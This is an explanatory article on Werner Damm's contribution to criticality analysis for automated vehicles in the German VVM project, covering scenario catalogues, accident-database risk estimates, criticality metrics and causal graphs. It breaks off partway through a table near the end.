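# Werner Damm and the criticality analysis of automated vehicles in the VVM project

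## Why the method was needed and what Werner Damm contributed

Criticality analysis is a procedure for finding the factors that make road traffic dangerous and working out how each one does so. Developers of driverless cars can use the results to design tests and to argue that a car is safe enough to release. The procedure comes from VVM, a publicly funded German research project on verifying and validating automated vehicles in cities. *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. The computer scientist Werner Damm and Roland Galbas of the car-parts maker Bosch had published a proposal in 2018 that anticipated its main ideas. Galbas became one of the 2021 paper's six authors, but Damm did not.

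### Why test mileage is not enough

Showing that a driverless car is safe by driving it and counting accidents would take too long, because serious accidents are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that this would require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the day would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to cover that distance.

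In RAND's simplest case, a driverless car is exactly as dangerous as US traffic at the time, which killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The probability that the car covers *n* miles without a death is about (1 − 1.09/100,000,000)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 275 million. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the car does no worse than human drivers therefore needs about 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites this RAND figure. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) adds in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of automated and autonomous Systems* that developers would have to repeat this testing for every new system, and even for a slightly modified one.

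Fleets have since begun to reach such distances. Quartz (2026) reported that by March 2026 the robotaxis of the American company Waymo had driven over 220 million miles in five cities, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. This is strong evidence about that fleet on the mapped urban roads it uses, but it came after the cars had gone into service, and the RAND argument concerns what a developer can know beforehand. Small samples also provide little evidence about the most severe crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reached statistical significance for airbag and injury crashes after 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would still have no such crashes about 30 percent of the time.

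City traffic is also an open context, meaning an environment whose possible situations nobody can list in advance, and driving more test miles does not change that. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) describes such a context as having infinitely many features and interactions, which no formal description can exhaust, and as changing over time, so new features can appear after the car is already on sale. Statistics from test drives apply to later driving only if the test drives are representative, and what counts as representative depends on the car. Metal structures beside the road may matter a great deal to a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until a manufacturer fits a sensor that responds to it. Someone therefore has to analyse traffic, task and vehicle together before the test mileage can support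 conclusions about later driving.

### Scenario catalogues and the German projects

Developers can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. They draw up a catalogue of scenarios, expose the car or its software to each one in a largely virtual test environment, and check its reactions automatically. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) consider distance-based testing infeasible from Level 3 of the SAE scale upwards. At Level 3, the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no such person within its specified domain, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

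Germany's car industry and research institutes pursued this approach in a family of projects. *Application of SET Level results in the VVMethods Project* (Galbas, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) summarises the projects' dimensions. PEGASUS, with 17 partners, built the basic framework for highways. VVM, with 23 partners, ran from July 2019 to June 2023 and addressed city traffic, where pedestrians, cyclists, junctions and parked vehicles create a much wider range of situations.

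With a catalogue, proof of safety depends on how complete the list is rather than on the number of miles driven. If the list omits a dangerous kind of situation, the car can pass every test and still fail on the road. Criticality analysis is meant to address this gap by reducing the open context to a finite and manageable set of items that explain how critical situations arise.

*Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) repeats the 2021 definition of criticality as the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation continues. An analyst assesses this risk by considering how likely each kind of harm is, how the actors move and behave, and what restricts their actions. The analyst looks ahead until the actors have done what they intended, such as crossing a junction. Criticality rises as fewer options for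 avoiding harm remain. For a whole scenario, the analyst aggregates the values over time.

Scenarios themselves come at four levels of detail, and one of VVM's simulated cases serves to show them.

- A functional scenario describes the case in ordinary language: a pedestrian steps onto a crossing from behind parked vehicles as an automated car approaches.
- An abstract scenario turns this into formal constraints. It might require that a parked vehicle block the line of sight and that the two paths meet, and leave everything else open.
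- A logical scenario gives numerical ranges. In the VVM simulation the car starts at 2 to 30 km/h, the pedestrian walks at 1 to 10 km/h, and their meeting point varies by up to 1.01 metres to either side.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value for each of these, say 20 km/h and 5 km/h.

The functional, logical and concrete levels are older. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025), the abstract level dates from the 2021 paper, and the industry standard OpenSCENARIO DSL adopted its definition in 2022. The abstract level is declarative, meaning that the scenario's author states what must hold and software finds cases that satisfy it. Damm and colleagues had introduced a graphical language for such descriptions, Traffic Sequence Charts, in 2017.

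Even the term "concrete scenario" has two meanings. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) distinguishes scenarios that contain every road user's complete trajectory from those that specify only the starting conditions. The distinction matters for testing because the car under test has to choose its own trajectory.

### Damm's role

Damm formerly headed the department for safety-critical embedded systems at the University of Oldenburg and sat on the board of OFFIS, an Oldenburg computer science institute that now lists him as an honorary member. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Prof Dr Werner Damm*, his research includes formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification, and he belonged to a working group of the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving.

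Christian Neurohr led the criticality analysis in VVM, as he states in *VVMethods Approach for dealing with Edge Cases* (2021). Damm is not an author of that paper or of the team's 2023 report, but in the report Neurohr and colleagues credit Damm and Galbas with two ideas. The first is to divide the search for dangerous factors by perception, so the team looked for factors relevant to human traffic separately from those that become relevant because a machine relies on sensors. The second is the hypothesis of saturation, which holds that at some point further data and knowledge stop revealing new relevant factors.

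Both ideas go back to Damm and Galbas (2018), in *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation*. It is hard to say how much of that paper is Damm's own. Damm and Galbas thank more than a dozen colleagues at OFFIS and Bosch for developing the concepts with them in a series of workshops, and they also draw on a 2016 workshop about a future project on validating autonomous vehicles. However, the paper's appeal to hybrid systems and formal verification closely matches Damm's earlier research.

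### The 2018 proposal, step by step

Damm and Galbas start from a database of recorded traffic. It may combine measurements from test vehicles, recordings from roadside equipment and accident records, with labels that closely match what happened. They then make the deliberately unrealistic assumptions that the car perceives everything correctly and has full control of its motion, so any remaining danger comes from the traffic situation itself.

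Under these assumptions, a learning algorithm searches for the hazards behind the accidents in the database. A hazard is a yes-or-no statement about a situation, such as "the road is icy" or "the lateral distance is too small". The algorithm adds a hazard to the list if it is necessary, relative to the database, for some type of accident, meaning that the hazard is present in every recorded scenario that ends in an accident of that type.

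The algorithm uses counterexamples to refine its list of hazards. Suppose the initial list contains only "wet road surface", and the database contains cars that left a bend and hit a tree. Many cars took similar bends on wet roads without crashing, so wetness does not explain the accidents. The algorithm therefore refines the hazard to "enough water for aquaplaning", which explains them when combined with the speed and the bend. It repeats this until the list accounts for every accident type in the data. Researchers in formal verification use the same technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, to find a description of a system that is just detailed enough to prove it safe.

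The test for necessity, as stated, is loose. A feature present in every recording, such as a paved surface, passes it trivially. If cars in the database slide into trees on both ice and standing water, neither hazard counts as necessary for "car hits tree in a bend" until someone splits the accident type or merges the two hazards. Damm and Galbas leave the rigorous justification of the procedure to a companion paper.

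The search ends when the list is "DB-complete", meaning complete relative to the database, at a chosen confidence level *cl*, which works as an error bound despite its name. With *cl* = 0.01, there is a less than 1 percent probability that the list lacks a hazard that is observable in the database and contributed to an accident recorded there. If nobody recorded tyre wear, the algorithm cannot detect that worn tyres contributed, and the 1 percent does not cover kinds of accident that do not yet appear in the data.

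The algorithm then models how road users behave. For each combination of road user and elementary situation, such as a cyclist at a roundabout, it fits a probabilistic hybrid automaton. This is a model with modes such as braking or turning, continuous motion within each mode, and random switches between modes. The models reproduce rule-breaking and reckless driving as often as they occur in the data.

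Software then generates the test catalogue from the hazards and models. It simulates combinations of hazards, situations and road users, steers the simulations towards higher risk, and adds missing test scenarios. It stops when the probability that a car passing every test would still exceed the tolerated risk is below *cl*. Statistical model checking provides the evidence for this probability by running many random simulations to bound how often a property fails.

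Damm and Galbas base the tolerated level on rule 2 of the German ethics commission, which allows automated vehicles only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human drivers. They want to use GIDAS, a German database of investigated and reconstructed accidents, to determine how well people control each hazard. Accident records are not enough for this because they omit drivers who handled the hazard without an accident, so the comparison would also need recordings of ordinary driving. Neurohr and colleagues later listed this omission among the limits of GIDAS.

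Damm and Galbas relax the assumptions only at this stage. For perception, the algorithm learns which environmental conditions cause errors in each type of sensor, and then how often the complete perception system errs when none of those conditions is present. Engineers inject both kinds of error into the simulations to see whether the car still controls the risk. For control, the engineers add component failures, whose probabilities Damm and Galbas take as known, and the limits of human drivers in cars that hand back control. Testing driving decisions first and robustness afterwards keeps the catalogue smaller. This assumes that the two can be separated without missing dangerous interactions between them, and Damm and Galbas again promise the mathematical analysis in a separate paper.

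### Why a finite catalogue might suffice

Damm and Galbas give two reasons for expecting the process to end with a finite list. The more intuitive one is that people learn to drive. If traffic had no underlying structure, a few dozen hours of lessons could not prepare anyone for situations they had never met. This is a good reason to believe that traffic has some structure, but a weaker one to believe that the structure is a list, or that a learning algorithm trained on recordings will find it. Damm and Galbas call this last point a key assumption. Human success is also weak evidence about sensor failures, which human drivers do not have.

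The other reason is mathematical. Within one mode, a vehicle or pedestrian moves continuously, so small differences in speed or distance usually change the outcome only slightly, and similar cases can share one description. Only finitely many mode changes occur in a finite stretch of time. Since there are also finitely many modes, each with finitely many groups of cases, the set of scenarios is finite. Damm had worked on related results for hybrid systems, where safety questions that are undecidable in general become decidable once the system tolerates small disturbances.

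The argument is weakest in the step from such models to real traffic. It applies to the learned models, and it requires that the hazard analysis has already found every change of mode that affects criticality, which is close to the completeness the argument should help establish. Damm and Galbas say that the analysis depends greatly on learning good models of the environment, and that pedestrian models in particular need significant further research. A finite number of combinations can also be very large. Fifty hazards, each present or absent, allow about a million billion combinations.

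Damm and Galbas outline a method in the paper but do not test it in an experiment. Its guarantee holds only as long as the situations that cars meet on the road follow the probability distributions in the database. A catalogue learned in one country may fail in another with different hazards or driving habits. Traffic within a country also changes, so they propose continued monitoring after release.

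### The assumptions of the 2021 method

The VVM team still aimed for a finite list, based on two explicit assumptions about traffic. The first is that the number of relevant criticality phenomena, meaning factors or combinations of factors associated with increased criticality, is limited and manageable. The second is that these phenomena leave traces in a growing body of information. In slides from May 2021, Neurohr (2021) linked the first assumption to the finiteness of the results and the second to their completeness.

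The claim clearly resembles the one from 2018 but is more modest, because neither assumption carries a confidence level. The team also uses broader sources of information, combining data with expert knowledge, whereas Damm and Galbas relied mainly on machine learning. After several years of applying the method, Neurohr and colleagues described their evidence for the assumptions as non-conclusive and confined it to Level 4 and 5 automated passenger cars equipped with cameras, radar and lidar in German urban areas. They concede that nobody can prove the assumptions formally, but think they are likely to hold "in some form", depending on what an analyst counts as manageable and relevant.

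The assumption about traces has a practical gap because it does not specify how often they must appear. A factor that plays a part once in a billion kilometres will show up in driving data about that often. Unless an expert thinks of it sooner, the analyst has to wait until about that distance has been driven, which brings back part of the mileage problem.

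## How to find and rank the factors that make traffic dangerous

Criticality analysis has three connected branches. In the method branch, which guides the other two, analysts take one suspected criticality phenomenon at a time, define it, check whether it is associated with increased criticality, and then work out why. The information branch supplies recorded traffic data, accident files, expert knowledge and criticality metrics, and stores the findings. When the data do not contain the situations needed to answer a question, analysts use the scenario branch to specify a class of scenarios featuring the phenomenon and generate examples, for instance in simulation. They repeat this process with further phenomena until they reach saturation.

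### From a suspicion to a definition

The worked example in the 2021 paper was occlusion, in which an object hides one road user from another. It included narrower versions such as the occluded pedestrian and the occluded vehicle. Most drivers could name this danger without data, and the method allows analysts to start from such knowledge. Wellßow's master's thesis on this step, *Entwurf eines Prozesses zur Formalisierung sicherheitsrelevanter Phänomene für das automatisierte Fahren* (2022), proposes collecting candidate factors from guided brainstorming, accident databases, videos of critical situations and driving school catalogues.

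Analysts need a precise definition of a phenomenon before they can search data for it. "Occlusion" could mean that a van hides a pedestrian completely or only up to the shoulders, and from the driver or from a camera on the roof. If analysts count different things under one name, they cannot compare their figures. Wellßow therefore has them describe each phenomenon in a restricted vocabulary with a fixed grammar, and then translate the description into formal logic. The basis is description logic, which defines classes of things and the relations between them. It handles time poorly, so other formalisms add statements such as "the van hides the pedestrian until the car has passed the junction". Software can then work out that "occluded pedestrian" is a special case of "occlusion", which becomes useful once a catalogue has hundreds of entries.

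Analysts next estimate how strongly the phenomenon is associated with criticality. They choose a metric that should show its effect and a threshold for a sufficient association. If the association is too weak, they broaden the phenomenon, narrow it, or discard it. Occlusion in general might show little effect because most hidden objects never come near the car, while "pedestrian hidden beside a crossing" might show a large one. A very narrow phenomenon might be too rare to measure until analysts merge it with similar ones.

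If the association is strong enough, the analysts check whether an earlier explanation already covers the phenomenon. If none does, they move to the causal half of the method. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) bases this half on causal graphs. Neurohr and colleagues added the separate estimation step after 2021 and had applied it to only a few examples by the end of the project.

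### The catalogue of phenomena

The VVM team first kept its phenomena in a spreadsheet and later moved them to a graph database, which also stores the links between entries. On 31 March 2022 the database held 299 phenomena, some of which overlap because general and specific versions have their own entries. It had 308 links from a phenomenon to a more specific one and 283 between phenomena that reinforce each other. Only 36 links pointed to partial evidence, which suggests that most entries still rested on expert judgement.

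Each entry has one or more subject tags, most commonly dynamics (111 phenomena), perception (108) and unpredictability (89). Other tags show which sensors the phenomenon affects. These sensor tags refine the 2018 split between perfect and real perception by adding an intermediate level, perception with perfect technology, where sensors make no errors within the limits of their type.

A perfect camera has unlimited resolution and no noise, but it still records only visible light from its field of view, so it cannot record a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Sun glare that overexposes the image is a problem of real cameras. The distinction is useful because engineers can work out the limits of a perfect camera by reasoning before anyone has built the car, but they have to observe a real camera's errors in a particular product and generalise from them. The database tags 32 phenomena as relevant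 to a perfect camera and 35 to a real one. The figures are 28 and 22 for lidar, and 21 and 22 for radar. The database also tags 23 phenomena as relevant to real perception algorithms.

### Recognising phenomena in recorded traffic

To find these phenomena in recordings, software needs an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) presents one for city traffic. It sorts traffic into six layers, including the road network, roadside structures, moving objects, weather and digital information, and defines terms within them. For example, a bicyclist is a human who rides a bicycle, and a pedestrian crossing is a rectangle on the ground to which a particular German traffic sign applies.

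Suppose the team wants to find every case in which a cyclist improperly rides across a pedestrian crossing. The software first turns the recorded coordinates and speeds into statements about individual objects, such as "this is a human", "the human rides that bicycle" and "the bicycle is on that rectangle". A program called a reasoner then applies the definitions and infers that the phenomenon is present, although nobody labelled it in the recording. Westhofen and colleagues tried this with a fixed set of phenomena on drone recordings of German junctions. The software also records when each phenomenon occurs, so analysts can see which ones tend to come first and get an initial hint about causes.

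Phenomena can also give an earlier warning than metrics. In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, a kindergarten at pick-up time makes it likely that children are beside the road, and their presence makes unpredictable movements likely. A metric such as the braking needed to avoid a collision changes only at the end of that chain, when someone is already close. But the approach can only find phenomena that the recording captures. A drone video shows a parked van but not how slippery the road is, so it can't be used to detect "reduced friction", however exactly the term is defined.

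### What the accident database shows

The team's largest search for phenomena used the crash database GIDAS. Its investigators record crashes with personal injury around Hannover and Dresden, with more than 2,500 parameters per crash, according to *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025). In the VVM study of GIDAS, published in 2023, Stefan Babisch and colleagues began with 166 candidate phenomena relevant to human traffic. They translated these directly into database queries, without the formal definitions, and could identify 116. The other 50 may still be dangerous, since a query can find only what investigators record.

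The study covers 12,997 urban accidents involving a passenger car. *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*, by Schoenawa and Neurohr, gives this number, and the bars of the chart in the VVM report add up to it. The text of the VVM report gives 15,417, but its percentages are correct only for a total of 12,997. For example, it lists occlusion as present in 2,978 cases, or 22.9 percent.

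Accidents involved about six phenomena on average, most often five and at most 17. Schoenawa and Neurohr describe a fatal accident with 16, among them night, rain, tram rails, worn lane markings, a pedestrian in dark clothing and another road user who ignored a red light. Only 94 accidents, or 0.7 percent, had none of the listed phenomena. This doesn't show that the list contains the factors that mattered, because entries as broad as "intersection" and "speed" would turn up in most city accidents anyway.

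Babisch and colleagues then estimated the risk associated with each phenomenon, which the team also intends as a human benchmark for release decisions. Within German urban traffic, the risk for a phenomenon *CP* and a given severity of injury is a product of three factors:

Risk = P(*CP*) × P(accident | *CP*) × P(severity | accident, *CP*)

The factors are exposure (how often drivers meet the phenomenon), controllability (how often an accident then follows) and severity. GIDAS contains only accidents, so it cannot supply the first two separately. Their product, however, is the probability that the phenomenon and an accident occur together, which can also be written the other way round:

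Risk = P(*CP* | accident) × P(accident) × P(severity | accident, *CP*)

The first factor is now the share of accidents in which the phenomenon was present, which the database contains. For occlusion, the study calculates 189 injury accidents per billion kilometres. Of these, 17.2 percent caused at least one serious or fatal injury, which gives about 32.5 such accidents per billion kilometres (189 × 0.172). The published value is 32.6 because of rounding.

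| Phenomenon | Share of accidents | Injury accidents per billion km | With serious or fatal injury | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned paths intersect | 55.1% | 455 | 70.3 | 1.4 |
| Occlusion | 22.9% | 189 | 32.6 | 0.4 |
| Another road user violates right of way | 20.3% | 168 | 30.2 | 0.9 |

Strong braking ranks first by injury accidents, with 476, followed by intersections with 457, and occlusion ranks eighth. The order can change with severity, because right-of-way violations rank below occlusion for injury accidents but are associated with about twice as many fatal ones.

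### Why a high rank does not mean a dangerous factor

Neurohr and colleagues note that the ranking essentially reflects how often the phenomena occur. This follows from the formula, because the last factor equals 1 when the analyst counts injury accidents of any severity, and P(accident) is the same for every phenomenon, at roughly 825 per billion kilometres. Only the share of accidents in which each phenomenon is present determines the order. A phenomenon present in many accidents would therefore rank high even if it were just as common in uneventful driving.

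To find out whether driving with occlusion is more dangerous than driving in general, an analyst has to divide occlusion's share of accidents by its share of all driving. If occlusion were present during 5 percent of urban driving, accidents would be about 4.6 times as frequent with it as on average. If it were present during 22.9 percent, they would be no more frequent than average. Its rank and its 189 accidents per billion kilometres would be the same in both cases. Hard braking, the top-ranked phenomenon, illustrates another problem, because drivers often brake hard in response to a danger that already exists.

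The team proposes using the ranking to decide which phenomena to study first, which is reasonable. Neurohr and colleagues also treat calculating the values as the step that estimates association with criticality, which is harder to accept. The project defines a phenomenon as being associated with *increased* criticality, and accident counts alone do not show an increase.

The database also limits the conclusions because it lacks near misses and crashes without injury, and because its accidents reflect the abilities of human drivers, which differ from those of an automated car. The 166 candidates included no purely sensor-related phenomena.

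### Measuring danger without an accident

Metrics allow analysts to compare critical and uncritical moments in ordinary traffic, where accidents are too rare to help. The best known is time to collision (TTC), which dates from 1972. At time *t*, for two road users *A*₁ and *A*₂, it is

TTC(*A*₁, *A*₂, *t*) is the smallest *s* ≥ 0 for which d(*p*₁(*t* + *s*), *p*₂(*t* + *s*)) = 0, or ∞ if no such *s* exists.

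Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the predicted positions and d is the distance between them. A simple version assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Under this assumption, a car 20 metres behind another and 5 metres per second faster has a TTC of 4 seconds.

This works well when one car is closing in on another from behind. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review of such metrics, explains that it often fails at junctions. Suppose the paths of a car and a pedestrian cross, and the car will reach the crossing point in 2 seconds and the pedestrian in 2.5. If the model treats both as points, they never occupy the same place at the same time, and the TTC is infinite. Giving them realistic sizes catches some of these cases, but the TTC is still infinite for any near miss that the model predicts will end without contact. It is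 also infinite when a car follows a few metres behind another at the same speed.

The 2021 paper introduced a metric for crossing paths, the predictive encroachment time, which is the difference between the two predicted arrival times. In the pedestrian example it is 0.5 seconds, a clear warning. However, it is zero for two road users who are each 20 seconds away, even though they have plenty of time to adjust. The team's scaled version uses the difference between the squared arrival times, so the same half-second gap counts as less critical further away, but it still gives zero when the predicted times are equal. In *Application of Evolutionary Algorithms to Analyze Criticality in Urban Traffic Scenarios*, Fehnker (2022) fixed this by setting a minimum value for the gap and multiplying it by the time until the first arrival.

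How critical a scenario appears can depend on the metric. A metric called MerLin measures how much bell-shaped zones around road users overlap. In a VVM simulation with 100,000 variants of a pedestrian crossing, MerLin was close to its maximum for a slow car that had stopped safely in front of the crossing. Another metric showed nothing unusual in such cases. The review by Westhofen and colleagues recommends using several metrics together in cities, and Westhofen maintains an online catalogue, *Criticality Metrics* (2026), from which analysts can choose.

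### Setting a threshold

Analysts need a threshold to decide which values of a metric count as critical. Commonly used thresholds for TTC range from one to three seconds. One way to choose a threshold is to have people rate scenarios as critical or uncritical and find the threshold that best reproduces their ratings. Sensitivity is the share of critical scenarios that the metric flags, and specificity is the share of uncritical ones that it does not flag. Raising the TTC threshold flags more scenarios of both kinds, which raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The analyst picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's *J*, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1.

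Fehnker did this for simulated city scenarios. For TTC, the best threshold gave a sensitivity of about 0.71 and a specificity of about 0.94, so *J* was 0.65. That threshold was 0.24. The definition implies that the unit is seconds, in which case the threshold would be far below the usual range and much too late for a warning.

Even a metric with a specificity of 0.94 raises many false alarms when critical moments are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 recorded scenes are critical, a metric with that specificity and a sensitivity of 0.71 finds 71 of them and raises nearly 6,000 false alarms. An analyst could still use it to select scenes for closer inspection, but could not assume that every flagged scene is dangerous.

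The ratings behind these figures were Fehnker's own impressions, and Fehnker had also invented one of the metrics being tested. According to Neurohr and colleagues, the validation worked in one fairly simple scenario and failed in the other two, which Fehnker therefore left out of the later search for critical cases. The TTC curve is labelled "Scenario 2", while the results of that search are labelled "Scenario 1", so the calibration seems to come from a scenario in which the validation failed. The calibration illustrates the technique but gives no reason to adopt the threshold. Neurohr and colleagues suggest asking more people to rate the scenarios, which would at least show whether raters agree.

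### Newer tests of the metrics

Later work confirms that TTC misses a lot, though how much depends on what counts as critical. In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) checked whether metrics flagged the object the car was about to hit in 159 simulated accidents. TTC flagged it at least once in 97.7 percent of scenarios, but in only 17 to 35 percent of individual frames, depending on the threshold, which ranged from one to four seconds. With the one-second threshold, the first flag came on average about a second before impact.

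Another metric, time to accident, looked far better because it flagged the object in 97.6 percent of frames. But the test didn't penalise false alarms, so a metric that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with over five million labelled objects, showed that time to accident came close to doing this. It caught 97 percent of critical objects, but only 8 percent of the objects it flagged were critical. TTC rarely raised false alarms, since 99 percent of the objects it flagged were critical, but it caught just 8 percent of critical objects and 3 percent of critical pedestrians.

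These percentages depend heavily on the labels. The data are again simulated, and there is no accepted standard for calling an object critical. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues derived some labels from existing metrics, including TTC, and others from whether an object could reach the car's path. The second rule is deliberately cautious and labels many pedestrians critical who would never have stepped into the road, so TTC scores worse than it would if tested against actual conflicts. Even so, the low figure for pedestrians is a concern for a project about city traffic.

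Traffic researchers often apply a different standard. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which examines hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road, describes a long debate in which a substitute measure's validity depends on whether it leads to the same conclusions as crash data. Neither Fehnker's ratings nor the simulated labels can show whether the metrics in criticality analysis meet this standard. The team would have to show that more people get hurt in the places and conditions where a metric indicates high criticality.

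## How to test whether a factor causes danger

Even a metric that tracked injuries perfectly would show only that danger is higher when a factor is present. Engineers need to know what would happen if they changed the factor, and removing it can sometimes increase the danger.

### Why association is not enough

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a camera that detects objects on the road. In the paper's illustrative figures, the camera misses 5.5 percent of objects overall. The probability tables imply that it misses 8.2 percent of dim objects and 4.8 percent of bright ones, so an engineer might decide to brighten the pictures.

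That would be a mistake, because the weather affects both brightness and detection. Bright objects are common in sunshine, when the camera works well anyway, and dim ones are common in snow, when it works badly. A common cause like this is called a confounder. To remove its influence, the analyst calculates the miss rate separately for each type of weather and then averages the results according to how common each type is. The weather is sunny 60 percent of the time, rainy 30 percent and snowy 10 percent, and the camera misses 4, 8 and 10.5 percent of bright objects respectively. If every object were bright, it would therefore miss

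0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

The same calculation gives 5.75 percent for dim objects and 5.1 percent for medium brightness, the best setting. Software designed from the raw association raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 percent, while software that shifts pictures towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 percent.

Confounding can also exaggerate a real effect. In a larger example from Gansch and colleagues, again with invented data, traffic density and object size influence both occlusion and detection. In a raw comparison, removing all occlusion appears to cut missed detections by a factor of about 2.5. After adjustment for confounding, the factor is about 2.0.

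### Causal graphs and interventions

The VVM team based its causal analysis on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The analyst draws a graph in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one variable to another means the first may directly influence the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence. The arrows must not form a loop.

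Pearl's do-operator distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(miss | bright) is the miss rate among objects that happen to be bright. P(miss | do(bright)) is the miss rate if someone made every object bright and changed nothing else. To model this in the graph, the analyst deletes all arrows pointing into brightness and fixes its value. The weather then no longer affects brightness, but it still affects the camera.

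Often the analyst can calculate the result of such an intervention from ordinary observations. This requires an adjustment set, a group of variables *S* that removes the confounding between a factor *X* and an outcome *Y*:

P(*Y* = *y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σₛ P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s*)

In the camera example, *S* contains only the weather. In general, an adjustment set must block every path between *X* and *Y* that begins with an arrow into *X*, and must not contain any effects of *X*.

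Adding variables to an analysis can make it less reliable, because selecting cases by a common effect can create an association between unrelated factors. Suppose icy roads and distracted drivers are unrelated in ordinary traffic, and either can cause a crash. Distraction will be more common among crashes on dry roads than among crashes on ice, since something other than ice must have caused the dry-road crashes. An analyst who uses only an accident database such as GIDAS has already selected cases in this way.

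Software can find adjustment sets from the graph alone, before anyone collects data. However, the sets are reliable only if the graph is correct. If the analyst has overlooked a common cause, the formula still produces a number, and the error cannot be detected from that number.

A randomised trial would depend less on the graph, but *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* explains why trials are rarely possible in traffic. Researchers may not spread black ice on a public road, and they could hardly obtain consent from everyone who drives past. Results from a test track carry over to public roads only if the causes work the same way on the track. Researchers also need a new trial for each question, whereas an analyst with a good graph can study many interventions using the same data.

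### What a causal relation contains

The 2021 paper defined a causal relation as a graph of statements about traffic. Koopmann and colleagues defined it more precisely as a graph together with a context. The graph must include the criticality phenomenon as a yes-or-no variable and a criticality metric with no arrows leading out of it. The context specifies which things exist in the scenario and what restrictions apply to them. A narrow context keeps the graph small but covers less traffic.

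An analyst usually needs a threshold to turn a phenomenon into a yes-or-no variable. American meteorologists call rain heavy above 7.6 millimetres an hour, while the German weather service uses 10. If the analyst sets the threshold far too low, drizzle counts as heavy rain and the measured effect of heavy rain may disappear.

With the graph in place, the analyst asks four questions:

- What brings the phenomenon about? The graph should explain when and why it occurs, for example how temperature and rain lead to an icy road.
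- How much does the phenomenon raise criticality? The average causal effect is the expected value of the metric when the analyst sets the phenomenon to "present", minus the value when the analyst sets it to "absent". The relative causal effect is the ratio of the two.
- How far does the phenomenon explain the criticality that the metric measures in the whole population of scenarios?
- How far does a safety principle lower criticality?

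For the third question, Koopmann and colleagues use the quantity

σ = 1 − E(*φ* | do(absent)) / E(*φ*)

where *φ* is the metric and E its expected value. This is the share of average measured criticality that would disappear if the phenomenon never occurred.

Their small numerical example looks at the effect of heavy rain on braking distance, coded as 0 for short and 1 for long. The average causal effect is 0.2 and the relative effect is 1.5, so heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 0.4 to 0.6. The value of σ is 0.1416, so about 14 percent of long braking distances would disappear without heavy rain.

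A strong effect can still explain very little if the phenomenon is rare. If heavy rain occurred only 1 percent of the time, with the same two probabilities and no confounding, the overall probability of a long braking distance would be 0.402 and σ would be about 0.5 percent. An engineer would look at σ to reduce total risk, but at the causal effect to make the car safe in heavy rain.

The example also shows how a wrong graph can look right. Koopmann and colleagues treat one model as reality and compare it with a second model, supposedly drawn by an expert, in which heavy rain has the wrong causes. The two models produce heavy rain equally often, so comparing frequencies gives a difference of exactly 0. A measure that includes the dependencies between variables gives 0.0141, and one based on the strength of causal influences gives 0.0181. Both measures detect the mistake, but Koopmann and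 colleagues set no limit above which an analyst should reject a graph. They offer the numbers as guidance for experts and leave statistical tests to future work.

### The model of reduced friction

The paper's main example is reduced friction between tyres and road, defined as a coefficient of friction of 0.4 or less. The context is a curved road or a junction, in any weather, with no temporary changes such as roadworks. One automated car is present, and no other vehicle affects what the car does.

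The graph has about 50 variables. Location and time influence the weather, which influences how wet or icy the road is. Friction depends on these conditions, the road surface, and the temperature, pressure and type of the tyres. It limits how hard the car can brake or steer. A separate part of the graph covers the planned route, speed limit and curvature of the road, which determine how much braking and steering the car needs.

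The metric compares the acceleration a planned drive requires with the acceleration the road allows. The brake threat number is the required braking divided by the available braking, and the steer threat number is the same ratio for sideways acceleration. Suppose the planned drive requires braking at 3 m/s². On a flat road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, about 7.8 m/s² is available, so the brake threat number is 0.38. With a coefficient of 0.3, only about 2.9 m/s² is available, so the number rises to 1.02 and the car cannot brake as hard as planned. Koopmann and colleagues intend to combine the two numbers into one metric but leave the formula open, because choosing it would take calibration experiments.

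To estimate the effect of friction on this metric, the team would have to measure friction, the inputs of the metric and the following adjustment set:

| Variables | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|
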